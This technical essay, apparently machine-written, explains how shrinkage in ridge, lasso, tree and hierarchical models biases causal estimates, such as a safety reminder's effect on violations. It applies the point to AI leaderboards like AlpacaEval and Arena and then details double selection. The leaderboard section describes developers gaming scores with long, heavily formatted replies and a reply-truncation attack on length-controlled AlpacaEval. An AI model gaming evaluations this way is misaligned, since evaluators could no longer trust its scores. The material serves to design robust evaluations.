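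Targeted selection is harmful because the controls that raise the chance of a violation also raise the chance of a reminder. Their contributions to the bias mostly have the same sign, so they add up. The regression can also shrink all the coefficients on these controls together and compensate by raising a single unpenalised coefficient, θ.

The better the logs predict the treatment, the less this substitution reduces accuracy. Suppose the reminder appears in 95% of risky conversations and 5% of the others, instead of 80% and 20%. The gap in X between the groups grows from 1.2 to 1.8, and the variance of X within each group falls from 0.64 to 0.19. A penalty of k = 0.16 now removes 46% of the coefficient instead of 20%. The bias is 0.05 × 0.46 × 1.8, or about 4.1 points, compared with 1.2 points before. That is enough to make the reminder look useless, whereas before, the same penalty hid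 less than a third of its benefit. Weak overlap makes the OLS estimate imprecise, which is visible as a wide interval, but it biases the ridge estimate with no comparable sign in the output.

### Simulations with a known effect

Hahn and colleagues measured the bias in simulated data with 1,000 observations and a true effect of 0.1. They used a prior closely related to the horseshoe, which pulls small coefficients strongly towards zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged. "Naive regularisation" here means applying that prior to the control coefficients in the outcome regression.

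The simulation with 35% coverage, mentioned earlier, had only one confounder among its 51 controls. It had a correlation of 0.7 with the treatment and a coefficient of 0.1. One other control affected the outcome, and the remaining 49 were noise. The average bias was 0.048, so a true effect of 0.1 was estimated as 0.148 on average. Omitting the confounder would have caused a bias of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the prior undid about two thirds of the adjustment. The intervals were less than half as long as those from OLS.

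In the other simulation, 14 of 57 controls affected the outcome, and seven of those were correlated with the treatment. The bias was 0.082, and coverage was 60%, compared with about 96% for OLS. The bias was larger than in the simulation with one confounder, and coverage was higher only because the intervals were more than twice as wide.

The lower variance did not make up for the bias in either simulation. With 51 controls, the mean squared error, which includes both, was 0.0053 for naive regularisation and 0.0020 for OLS. With 57 controls, it was 0.0097 for naive regularisation and 0.0026 for OLS.

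Hahn and colleagues then varied the strength of the confounding, using 100 observations and 30 controls. They adjusted the true effect each time so that the treatment's independent contribution to the outcome stayed the same.

| Share of treatment variance explained by controls | True effect | Bias, naive | Coverage, naive | Coverage, OLS | Mean squared error, naive | Mean squared error, OLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
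| 10% | 0.24 | −0.01 | 90% | 95% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.32 | −0.08 | 75% | 95% | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 90% | 0.71 | −0.45 | 23% | 95% | 0.239 | 0.035 |

Shrinkage is about as accurate as OLS when confounding is weak, but when confounding is strong, its estimate is too small by well over half of the true effect. In a noisier version, where the controls explained 5% of the outcome's variance instead of 70%, coverage fell from 43% under the weakest confounding to 0.2% under the strongest.

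DiTraglia and Liu found a partial exception when the outcome is very noisy. With 200 observations and 100 controls, the intervals from naive regularisation covered the true effect 49% of the time when there was little noise in the outcome, 56% when the noise doubled and 73% when it doubled again. At the highest noise level, its typical error was 0.34, the lowest of the seven methods they compared. Shrinkage can therefore be reasonable for getting a single best guess from very noisy data. But the intervals are still misleading, and claims that a safety measure works usually depend on them.

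Real data can show how much shrinkage changes an estimate, but not which estimate is right. Hahn and colleagues reanalysed a well-known dataset on legalised abortion and crime in US states, with 624 observations and 66 controls. For violent crime, OLS gave an entirely negative interval, from −0.171 to −0.090, while naive regularisation gave an entirely positive one, from 0.079 to 0.301. The paper calls the impact of the bias on these results minor, which is hard to reconcile with intervals of opposite sign. Both analyses used the same data and variables, so the difference comes from the prior, whether or not the controls are adequate.

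### The same bias in flexible models

Replacing the linear regression with a modern prediction model doesn't solve this problem. Any model that avoids overfitting has to favour some patterns over others, and the shrinkage then happens inside the model, where a developer can't see it by looking at a list of coefficients.

Suppose the developer trains a model on the conversations without a reminder, uses it to predict the violation rate the other conversations would have had without one, and compares that prediction with their actual rate. The correct predictions are 15% for risky conversations and 5% for the rest. Shrinkage might move both halfway towards 7%, the average for conversations without a reminder, giving 11% and 6%. Four fifths of the conversations with a reminder are risky, so the model predicts a rate of 10% for them without it, instead of the correct 13%. Their actual rate is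 9%, so the estimated effect is −1 percentage point instead of −4.

*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026), a study of workforce training programmes, warns of the same error in the other direction. If the model underpredicts what participants would have earned without training, the programme looks better than it is. The sign of the bias therefore depends on whether the outcome is good or bad. *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference* (2026) adds that regularisation errors do not average out to zero, and pass into the estimated effect to first order. In the example, a model that moved its predictions a quarter of the way towards the average would still cause half as much bias.

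The problem also appears in tests of BART, a widely used Bayesian method that adds up many small decision trees and whose prior favours trees with few splits. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* tested it on 250 observations with only two controls. Risk jumped when one control exceeded the other, and treatment was more likely when risk was higher. Trees split on one variable at a time, so they need many splits to approximate that diagonal boundary, whereas a single split on the treatment captures much of the same pattern. The bias was 0.27 for a true effect of 1, and coverage was 65%. Adding an estimated propensity score as a control reduced the bias to 0.14 and raised coverage to 95%.

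The paper acknowledges that this example was deliberately difficult for trees. But a later paper, *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026), treats the problem as general, calling it a well-known challenge for causal models based on BART. It cites Linero and Zhang's explanation that the default priors favour simple relationships in which the controls do little confounding.

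The kind of shrinkage matters too. Jacobs, van Wieringen and van der Pas (2026), in *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis*, simulated survival times for 100 patients with 500 controls. Five controls were strong confounders. Between one and 20 others were weak ones, which predicted treatment twice as strongly as the strong confounders but had only a quarter of their influence on survival. Such variables are easy to lose, because a model that predicts the outcome gains little from keeping them. They compared three tree-based methods:

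- One used a prior that concentrates the splits on a few controls. Its error rose sharply as the number of weak confounders grew, and its coverage fell.
- The horseshoe forest keeps every control and shrinks the trees' predictions instead. Its error stayed stable and its coverage stayed near 95%.
- A version of the Bayesian causal forest, which limits the size of the trees, also had a stable error, but its intervals were so wide that they almost always contained the truth.

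We can't credit the horseshoe forest's stability to its prior alone. Nearly the same prior, applied to the coefficients of a linear regression, gave Hahn and colleagues 35% coverage. The forest also uses an estimated propensity score, which Jacobs and colleagues included partly to reduce this bias. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that it is risky to discard controls that predict the outcome poorly but the treatment well. Single selection discards such controls because it chooses controls only by how well they predict the outcome.

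The bias can arise even in models that the analyst never trains. A prior-data fitted network is a neural network trained on millions of invented datasets that takes a whole new dataset as its input. TabPFN is the best-known example. The network's prior is implicit in the invented datasets. In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) examined that prior for three such networks. For each network, they drew 512 datasets of 10,000 rows from its training distribution and measured the gap between the true average effect and the raw difference between treated and untreated cases. The gaps clustered tightly around zero, so the networks had been trained mostly on data with little confounding. For comparison, the reminder's gap is −6 points, or about −0.22 standard deviations of the outcome.

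The size of the bias on a particular dataset is unknown because the networks are too complex for an exact calculation. Melnychuk and colleagues warn that it may decrease only slowly as the amount of data grows, or not at all. They also say that two of the networks, which were trained on datasets built for causal questions, may already correct for some of it. Their remedy, like the fix for BART, uses the propensity score.

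### When shrinkage does little harm

The ridge formula multiplies three things, so the bias is small whenever one of them is.

Randomising the treatment makes ρ small. In an experiment, controls fixed before the treatment differ between the groups only by chance, and *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* notes that ridge is then nearly unbiased. With 1,000 conversations split evenly at random, the average of X typically differs between the groups by about 0.06. Halving the coefficient on X would then shift the estimate by about 0.16 points, which is negligible next to the standard error of 1.7. An analyst can therefore use penalised regression to adjust the results of a randomised holdout. This doesn't hold for variables that the treatment affects. A developer who wants to know how much of the reminder's effect comes from shorter replies has to adjust for reply length, which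 isn't random even if the reminder is. *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* identifies this as the step where the bias arises most directly.

In observational logs, shrinking a control's coefficient does not bias the estimated effect if the control is unrelated to the treatment and to the other controls. The same is true if the control has no influence on the outcome, because its true coefficient is already zero. But shrinking a control that is unrelated to the treatment can still shift the estimate if the control is correlated with a confounder, because the matrix R links the two coefficients.

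A developer who has read the code that adds the reminder knows that X matters, and can exempt its coefficient from the penalty, as θ already is. In the example with 99 useless controls, this moves the estimate from −2.3 back to −4. But it works only for confounders the developer can name, and in a log with thousands of variables, the dangerous ones may be weak, numerous and unfamiliar.

The remaining possibility is a penalty that is tiny compared with the sample. DiTraglia and Liu show that in large samples the bias is approximately

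(λ / n) × γ′β / Var(V),

where γ holds the coefficients from regressing the treatment on the controls and V is the part of the treatment that the controls leave unexplained. For the reminder, γ is 0.3 and Var(V) is 0.16. A penalty of λ = 100 in 10,000 conversations therefore causes a bias of about 0.09 points, far below the standard error of 0.66.

But the standard error also falls as the log grows, in proportion to 1/√n, and the bias has to fall faster for the interval to remain valid. If the penalty grows with the number of controls p, as in their analysis, the bias is of order p/n, which is negligible relative to the standard error only if p is much smaller than √n. For 10,000 conversations √n is 100, which fits the example above, where 100 controls produced a bias of nearly three standard errors. With a million conversations and the same 100 controls, the best penalty for prediction would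 cause a bias of only about 0.02 points, against a standard error of 0.07. However, analysts with a million conversations rarely use so few controls.

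## Penalised length and style controls in AI leaderboards

Chatbot leaderboards use regressions with shrunken control coefficients. The controls are usually reply length and formatting, because both people and AI judges tend to prefer long, heavily formatted replies. Developers can exploit this preference without improving the model. The treatment is which model wrote the reply, the outcome is a vote, and the model's coefficient becomes its published score. If a penalty shrinks the coefficient on length, the score still includes part of the advantage a model gets from writing longer replies.

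### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model judges replies to 805 instructions. For each instruction, the judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's reply to a baseline model's reply, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a prompt could easily change the win rate. When they prompted the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary replies was 22.9%. When they prompted it to give as much detail as possible, the win rate was 64.3%.

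Their correction is a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a win, ln(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds of a win = θ + φL + ψhₓ.

- θ is the tested model's strength relative to the baseline.
- L is the difference in length between the two replies, scaled so that very large differences count for little more than large ones. φ measures how strongly length affects this model's wins.
- hₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ measures how much the model's results depend on it.

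After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set L to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. The result estimates what the win rate would be if both replies had the same length.

The regression uses a ridge penalty, chosen by five-fold cross-validation, to avoid overfitting when there are few models or instructions. This penalty is probably mild, because there are few useless coefficients to suppress. One regression across all models estimates the instruction difficulties, which leaves each model with only three coefficients of its own and 805 comparisons to estimate them from.

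| Model | Win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

The variation across prompts, relative to the win rates, fell from about 25% to 10%. But GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 could still gain about 12 points by giving detailed replies instead of concise ones, almost as much as before. Some of that gain may be deserved, because a model told to be concise can leave out useful information, but some may be a length effect that the regression failed to remove. The win rates alone can't show how much of the gain comes from each.

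Correcting the scores also raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for a real improvement was borderline (p = 0.07).

AlpacaEval is now mainly of historical interest. Its baseline dates from 2023, and *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out of a set of 20 benchmarks that includes two newer chat tests with AI judges. The idea of controlling for length in a regression is still in use, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French leaderboard, traces current style controls back to it.

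### A penalty against truncated replies

Dubois and colleagues added a separate penalty on φ to stop developers from cheating by cutting most replies to a few characters and leaving only the best ones at full length. The short replies would nearly all lose, and without the penalty the regression would attribute those losses to length and predict a high win rate for replies of equal length.

Suppose a cheating model leaves 10% of its replies intact and wins 60% of those comparisons, but only 2% of the rest. Its raw win rate is 7.8%. With no penalty and no instruction term, the regression fits both groups exactly and gives a length-controlled win rate of 60%. If a penalty halves φ, θ has to account for more of the losses, and the length-controlled rate falls to about 32%. The same substitution made the safety reminder look harmful, but here the designers want it, so that the regression attributes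 poor performance to the model first and to length only afterwards.

When Dubois and colleagues tried the attack on GPT-4's replies, the raw win rate was 3.7%. The length-controlled win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. The penalty therefore removed more than half of the gain from the attack, but the length-controlled rate was still over three times the raw rate. Dubois and colleagues found that the penalty had an "imperceptible impact" on models whose replies hadn't been manipulated.

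That finding may not hold for models whose replies are always long. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether each model produced both long and short replies, which is a form of the overlap condition. One model in that paper wrote replies averaging 1,883 characters longer than Llama-3-8B-Instruct's. If L barely varies, the data can't separate θ from φ. The penalty on φ that discourages truncation then credits most of the advantage of length to the model, which can reward constant verbosity. The paper suggests prompting such models for shorter or longer replies to supply the missing variation.

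### Style control on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, shows users two anonymous replies and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression in which each model has a strength θ. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to it:

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + φ₁Z₁ + φ₂Z₂ + φ₃Z₃ + φ₄Z₄.

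The four Z's are based on the replies' length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each is the difference between the two replies' values divided by the sum of those values, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a much larger difference than 500 against 520. Length had the largest effect. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The controlled ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues.

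Arena uses the same style coefficients for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient φ for each. A developer who truncates one model's replies can therefore barely move Arena's coefficients. The drawback is that Arena's regression assumes length has the same effect for every model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025 because style had different effects in search.

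It is harder to establish how much Arena shrinks the coefficients. The formula that Li and colleagues published has no penalty. Arena has also described an extended Bradley-Terry regression for contests between combinations of parts, such as a model and its tools. This regression adds a penalty of λ times the l1 or l2 norm of the whole coefficient vector, to prevent overfitting and guarantee a unique solution. Arena names RedTeam Arena and Agent Arena as uses for it, but not the main text leaderboard.

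The leaderboards run on LMArena's open-source package *Arena-Rank*, whose documentation doesn't state which coefficients it penalises or how strongly. The package does seem to apply a penalty, since Huang and colleagues fitted their own ratings "with the regularization of Arena.ai's implementation". A reviewer who wants to know the penalty's strength has to look in the code.

Only differences in strength affect a Bradley-Terry regression's predictions, so adding the same constant to every model's strength leaves them unchanged. A penalty can make the solution unique, but it isn't necessary. *What Wins a Vote?* fits the regression without a penalty and then shifts the strengths so that they sum to zero. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) instead subtracts 0.01 times the sum of the squared strengths from the log-likelihood, a penalty that is negligible with a reasonable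 number of votes.

The same λ can have a negligible effect in one program and a substantial effect in another, depending on whether the program sums or averages the errors over votes. Suppose a squared penalty applies to the length coefficient, votes are close to evenly split, and half the variation in length remains after accounting for which models are competing. With 795 votes, λ = 0.01 shrinks the coefficient by about 0.02% if the program sums the errors and by about 14% if it averages them. The 14% figure doesn't depend on the number of votes. The formula in Li and colleagues averages the errors, while the extended regression sums them.

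### How much style stays in the rating

In 2024 Arena published a length coefficient of 0.249. On the usual rating scale, one unit of log-odds equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, so a model whose replies are typically one standard deviation longer than its opponents' gains about 43 points from length alone. If a penalty shrinks the coefficient by a fifth, about 9 of those points remain in the model's score after the adjustment, and a model with unusually short replies loses a similar amount. In an example ranking in the Arena-Rank documentation, five models are within about 8 points of each other, so an error of this size could reorder them.

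Style control changed the conclusion in a study by Huang and colleagues. They had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors compared the results with NVIDIA's own version. NVIDIA's version led the best agent-trained model by 21 points without style control, but the two were 1 point apart with it. If a penalty had halved all the style coefficients, the gap would have been about 11 points, overstating how far the agent fell short of NVIDIA's engineers.

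Chance probably matters more than the penalty in an arena that small. The 95% interval for the length coefficient ran from −0.036 to 0.370, or −6 to +64 rating points per standard deviation. A mild penalty has a much smaller effect. Chance matters less on a leaderboard with very many votes, but a penalty that grows with the number of votes would still bias the ratings.

The ratings would also change if the penalty covered the models' strengths, as it does in the extended regression. Every vote helps estimate the style coefficients, but only a model's own battles help estimate its strength. The penalty would therefore shrink the strength of a new model with few votes the most, so its rating would start too close to the average.

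### Length and style as mediators

Length is a mediator, unlike the risk of a conversation in the reminder example. The choice of model affects the reply's length, which then affects the vote. Dubois and colleagues describe length this way, but Li and colleagues call it a confounder, adding that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' preferences, applies the same kind of adjustment under the heading "confounder analysis".

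Arena draws the competing models largely at random and reweights the votes where it doesn't, so there is little confounding to remove. The rating without style controls estimates the total effect of getting one model's reply instead of another's, including the effect of style. The style-controlled rating estimates a controlled direct effect, which *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes as the preference "if everyone has the same style". Both are reasonable targets, but a rating with partly shrunken style coefficients estimates neither.

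Drawing the models at random isn't enough to identify the direct effect, because answer lengths aren't randomly assigned. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The length coefficient then includes some of the value of the reasoning, and the adjustment underrates models that explain their answers well. Shrinking the coefficient creates a bias in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

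*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that longer replies often contain more information. It divides a reply's quality into the amount of information, which depends on length, and traits such as correctness, which don't. Comparing replies at equal length can therefore leave out part of what users value. This is a reason to publish both ratings, as Huang and colleagues do.

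Experimenters can also assign a target length. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that adjusting for the actual length of replies removed too much of the effect under study. The researchers instead told the models to aim for 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and compared replies by assigned target, so the design had no length coefficient for a penalty to shrink. Assigned length reproduced most of the gap in how often a detector found disclosures in the replies. The researchers caution that length is therefore sufficient to produce most of the gap, but that this doesn't show it caused the original one.

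Some of Arena's newer controls do deal with confounding. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Its changelog reports that a model has an advantage if it comes from the same organisation as the earlier replies in the chat. Organisations whose models people often choose will get this advantage more often, which would inflate their ratings. Arena added a control for it in May, and a penalty on that coefficient would leave some of the inflation. Arena also added a control for the advantage a reply gets from appearing on the left. Shrinking that coefficient would do little harm if each model appears on both sides equally often.

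### Hierarchical models of evaluation results

Evaluators can shrink nuisance coefficients without choosing a penalty. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with nested data, such as repeated runs of tasks that belong to larger groups. Hierarchical Bayesian models of this kind treat task difficulties as draws from a common distribution. This moves each task's estimate towards the average, and further if the task has few runs, an effect called partial pooling.

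Partial pooling does little harm to a comparison of models if every model attempts every task equally often, because an error in a task's estimated difficulty then affects them all alike. Such errors bias the comparison when stronger or more expensive models get a different mix of tasks.

Suppose two models are equally good, and each passes 80% of its runs on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. Half the tasks are easy. Model A accounts for 80% of the runs on every easy task and 20% on every hard one, and model B accounts for the rest. The raw pass rates are 72% for A and 48% for B, a false gap of 24 points. A linear regression with an unshrunken coefficient for every task would remove the gap on average. With partial pooling, about 15 points would remain at five runs per task and about 3 points at 50 runs per task, even if the regression used the true variance of difficulty between tasks.

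A hierarchical model may also pool the effects of the AI models themselves, which is closer to penalising the treatment coefficient and makes the AI models look more alike than they are. Pooling can do the same to subgroups in a survey. Prolific's *HUMAINE* uses a hierarchical model to rank 27 AI models from 21,352 judgements by people in different demographic groups. If such a model pools the groups, a small group's ranking will move towards the overall one, which can hide a real difference in preferences.

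These risks have to be weighed against the errors from ignoring the data's hierarchical structure. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods which ignored it gave biased estimates and could produce spurious differences between AI models. Hierarchical Bayesian models had less bias on question-answering benchmarks. On a benchmark for agents, their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount and type of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. Stability is weaker evidence than low bias, because a prior can make an estimate stable but wrong by pulling it towards the same incorrect value each time.

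Whether pooling is appropriate also depends on what the score should represent. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on a wider population of similar questions. An evaluator who has run every model on every question can average the results to get accuracy on the fixed benchmark. Treating the questions as draws from a distribution makes more sense for the wider population, but the evaluator still has to check whether some models got easier questions than others.

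## Double selection, step by step

An analyst can use lasso only to choose the controls, then run OLS with the chosen ones. This removes the shrinkage, but leaving out the controls that lasso dropped can still bias the estimated treatment effect. Double selection chooses controls so that leaving out the rest causes little bias. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2014) developed the method in *Inference on Treatment Effects after Selection among High-Dimensional Controls* and proved when its confidence intervals are valid.

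### Single selection and the controls it drops

Single selection ignores how well the controls predict the treatment. A common version runs lasso for Y on the treatment D and the controls, leaving D unpenalised, then uses OLS to regress Y on D and the controls that lasso kept. To see how this fails, suppose the coefficient on X in the invented example is 0.01 instead of 0.05, with everything else unchanged.

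In 10,000 conversations, the t-value of X (its coefficient divided by its standard error) is then about 3.0. Most researchers would call that significant, but a rule that screens hundreds of variables has to be stricter, or it would keep many useless ones by chance. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2013), in *Supplementary Appendix for “Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls”*, use the cut-off Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2n)), where n is the number of conversations and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a value of the standard normal distribution. For 10,000 conversations the cut-off is 3.9, and the t-value of X falls below it in about four samples out of five.

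Dropping X biases the estimate by 0.01 × 1.2, or 1.2 percentage points, so the reminder appears to reduce violations by 2.8 points instead of 4. The reported standard error is only 0.54 points. In the samples where X is dropped, the nominal 95% interval contains the true effect about 40% of the time.

X has a t-value of about 75 in a regression of D on X, which is a clear warning, but single selection never runs that regression. Lasso also tends to drop the controls that cause the most confounding, because D can stand in for a control that closely tracks it.

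### The argument with one control

Belloni and colleagues explain the remedy with a single control. Leaving out the intercepts, the model is

Y = θD + βX + ζ,

D = γX + V,

where ζ and V are noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of ζ, let ρ be the correlation between D and X (0.6 for the reminder), and scale X to have a variance of 1. If the analyst drops X, the omitted-variable formula gives a bias of

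√n × βρ / σ standard errors.

With β = 0.01 and σ = 0.27, that is 100 × 0.01 × 0.6 / 0.27, or about 2.2.

Single selection almost always drops X in large samples if β is no larger than √(log n / n) × σ / √(1 − ρ²). At exactly that size, the bias is

√(log n) × ρ / √(1 − ρ²) standard errors.

For the reminder, this is 2.3 with 10,000 conversations, 2.8 with a million and 3.4 with a billion. It grows slowly but has no upper limit. The original X would be detectable in a larger log, but the standard error would also be smaller, and a weaker confounder just below the new threshold would then cause more bias relative to that error.

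The statisticians Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher had pointed out this problem in a series of critiques of inference after model selection. At every sample size, single selection's intervals fail badly for some values of β, and the analyst doesn't know β. This is true even though, for any fixed β, single selection eventually gives the right answer as the sample grows. The method is appealing because when β is exactly zero, leaving out X causes no bias and cuts the standard error from about 0.7 to 0.54 points.

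Double selection also tests X in the treatment equation and drops it only if both coefficients are small. Suppose both t-values sit exactly at the cut-off, z. Then β equals zσ / √(n(1 − ρ²)) and γ equals z / √n times the standard deviation of V. Substituting these into the bias formula leaves

z² / √n standard errors.

With 10,000 conversations this is 3.9² / 100, or 0.15, and with a million it is 0.02. Because z² grows only as log n, the bias is of order log n / √n and goes to zero as n grows. Double selection forces both factors of the bias to be small, whereas single selection forces only one.

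Choosing controls only by how well they predict the treatment has the opposite problem, because it can drop a control that barely predicts the reminder but strongly predicts violations.

### The procedure

The full method has four steps:

1. Run lasso of Y on all the controls, without D, and list the controls with non-zero coefficients.
2. Run lasso of D on all the controls, and list the controls with non-zero coefficients.
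3. Combine the two lists, and add any controls that there are other reasons to include.
4. Run OLS of Y on D and the combined list, and report the coefficient on D with a robust standard error.

The analyst throws away the shrunken coefficients from the first two steps and keeps only the names of the variables.

Step 1 can miss an important confounder. It leaves out D, so lasso selects X based on its total association with Y, which is β + θγ. For the reminder, θγ is −0.04 × 0.3 = −0.012. If β were 0.012, the reminder would exactly offset the extra danger of risky conversations, so risky and other conversations would have the same violation rate and X would not predict violations. A well-targeted safety measure could easily come close to this. Step 2 would still select X, because the reminder depends on it so strongly.

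In step 3, the analyst can add controls that lasso didn't select but the analyst knows are relevant, such as the inputs the code uses when it adds the reminder. The theory allows this if the added controls don't greatly outnumber the selected ones.

The standard error in step 4 should be robust to heteroscedasticity, meaning noise whose variance differs between observations. In the original example, the variance of violations is about 13 times larger for a risky conversation without a reminder (a 15% chance of a violation) than for an ordinary one with a reminder (1%). The basic theory also assumes independent observations. Logs often contain many conversations from the same user, so the analyst should group conversations by user when calculating standard errors.

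### The penalty and its loadings

Cross-validation chooses a penalty for prediction, but Belloni and colleagues use a formula designed to keep useless controls out. In the notation used earlier for lasso, each of the first two steps minimises

RSS + λ (l₁|b₁| + … + lₚ|bₚ|),

with

λ = 2c √n Φ⁻¹(1 − δ / (2p)) and lⱼ = √(average of Xᵢⱼ² εᵢ² over the n conversations).

They recommend c = 1.1 and suggest setting δ to the smaller of 1/n and 0.05. δ is roughly the chance that lasso selects any of the p controls by luck, and c adds a small safety margin. If the controls are uncorrelated, lasso keeps a control when its t-value exceeds c Φ⁻¹(1 − δ / (2p)). With 100,000 conversations, that cut-off is 5.9 for 100 controls and 6.7 for 10,000, so searching a hundred times as many variables raises it only slightly.

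The choice of δ matters more. An earlier version of the paper, *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls* (Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen, 2012), suggested 0.05, which would lower the cut-off for 100 controls from 5.9 to 3.8. A reviewer should therefore ask for the value of δ as well as the name of the method.

The lⱼ are penalty loadings, one per control. They make the selection independent of units, so it doesn't matter whether the log records length in tokens or thousands of tokens. They also allow for noise that varies between conversations. The noise terms εᵢ are unknown, so the analyst has to estimate the loadings in rounds:

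- Start with the residuals from a regression on a few controls, or on the intercept alone, and calculate the loadings.
- Run lasso, refit the selected controls by OLS, and recalculate the loadings from the new residuals.
- Repeat until the loadings settle. Belloni and colleagues stopped after at most five rounds in their simulations.

The same results hold for selection methods other than lasso if they pick a small set of controls that predicts both the outcome and the treatment well.

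### Approximate sparsity and the theorem

Double selection needs an assumption about the controls, because no method can estimate thousands of unrestricted coefficients from fewer observations. The general model is

Y = θD + g(Z) + ζ, D = m(Z) + V,

where Z stands for the logged information and g and m are unknown nuisance functions. Approximate sparsity means that a few controls capture nearly all of both functions. More exactly, some set of at most s controls approximates each function with a typical error no larger than a constant times √(s/n). The analyst doesn't have to know which controls these are, but s must be small enough that

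s² log²(max(p, n)) / n → 0.

In other words, s has to be well below √n, even though p may exceed n. This is again because the bias is a product of two errors. Lasso estimates each nuisance function with an error of about √(s log p / n), so the product is about s log p / n. That product has to be small compared with the standard error, which is proportional to 1/√n.

If this condition and some technical ones hold (for example, no small group of controls is nearly redundant), the estimate is approximately normal:

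√n (estimate − θ) / ω → N(0, 1), where ω² = E[V²ζ²] / (E[V²])².

If the noise ζ has a constant variance, ω² is Var(ζ) / Var(V), the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can achieve in this model. In large samples, the analyst therefore loses no precision by having to search for the controls.

The answer to Leeb and Pötscher is a further result about intervals. Let P range over all the data-generating processes that satisfy the conditions. Then

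the largest value over P of |coverage under P − 95%| → 0.

This limits the worst case at each sample size, so the limit holds even for awkward values of β as the sample grows. Statisticians call such intervals uniformly valid. They remain valid when lasso makes mistakes, provided that the controls it misses are unimportant.

The guarantee doesn't cover what Belloni and colleagues call "dense" models, in which many small coefficients matter and no short list of controls is adequate. It also describes the limit as the sample size grows, so results from real samples can fall short of it.

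Sparsity also depends on how the analyst codes the controls. Suppose a log covers 50 languages, and the risk of a violation is higher in English but identical in the other 49. If the baseline category is French, only the coefficient for English differs from zero. If the baseline is English, all 49 coefficients differ from zero. OLS gives the same treatment effect either way, but lasso may not. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023) shows that representations with few non-zero coefficients are rare in several simple settings, so software defaults are unlikely to produce one. The paper also surveys heavily cited papers that used such methods. For 76% of them, it was not possible to determine how the controls were coded.

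### A hundred weak confounders

Suppose the developer has 100,000 conversations and 100 weak confounders instead of one strong one. Each confounder is independent of the rest and coded ±1. If S is their sum, the probability of a reminder is 0.5 + 0.02 S, and the probability of a violation is 0.10 − 0.04 D + 0.003 S. (These formulas give impossible probabilities in about 1% of conversations, which makes little difference here.) The treatment D has a variance of 0.25, and the outcome noise has a standard deviation of about 0.27.

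In an OLS regression with all the controls, each one's t-value is 0.003 / (0.27 / √100,000), or about 3.5. The simple cut-off, Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2n)), is now 4.4, and the lasso formula above gives 5.9. Single selection with lasso therefore drops nearly all of them. Omitting all 100 biases the effect by

100 × 0.003 × 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.024.

The reminder appears to lower violations by 1.6 points instead of 4. The standard error is 0.17 points, so the bias is 14 standard errors, and the interval runs from −1.9 to −1.3. The simple cut-off wouldn't help much, since about 18 of the controls would pass it by luck, leaving a bias of nearly 2 points.

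Each control's t-value in the treatment equation is about 14, far above either cut-off. The penalty formula gives λ ≈ 3,700. With the loadings, lasso subtracts about 0.005 from each coefficient in the outcome equation and 0.0085 in the treatment equation. The outcome coefficients are only 0.0022 when D is left out, so they all shrink to zero. The treatment coefficients of 0.02 remain nonzero, so double selection keeps all 100 controls. Its estimate is centred on −4 points with a standard error of 0.19, and the interval runs from about −4.4 to −3.6.

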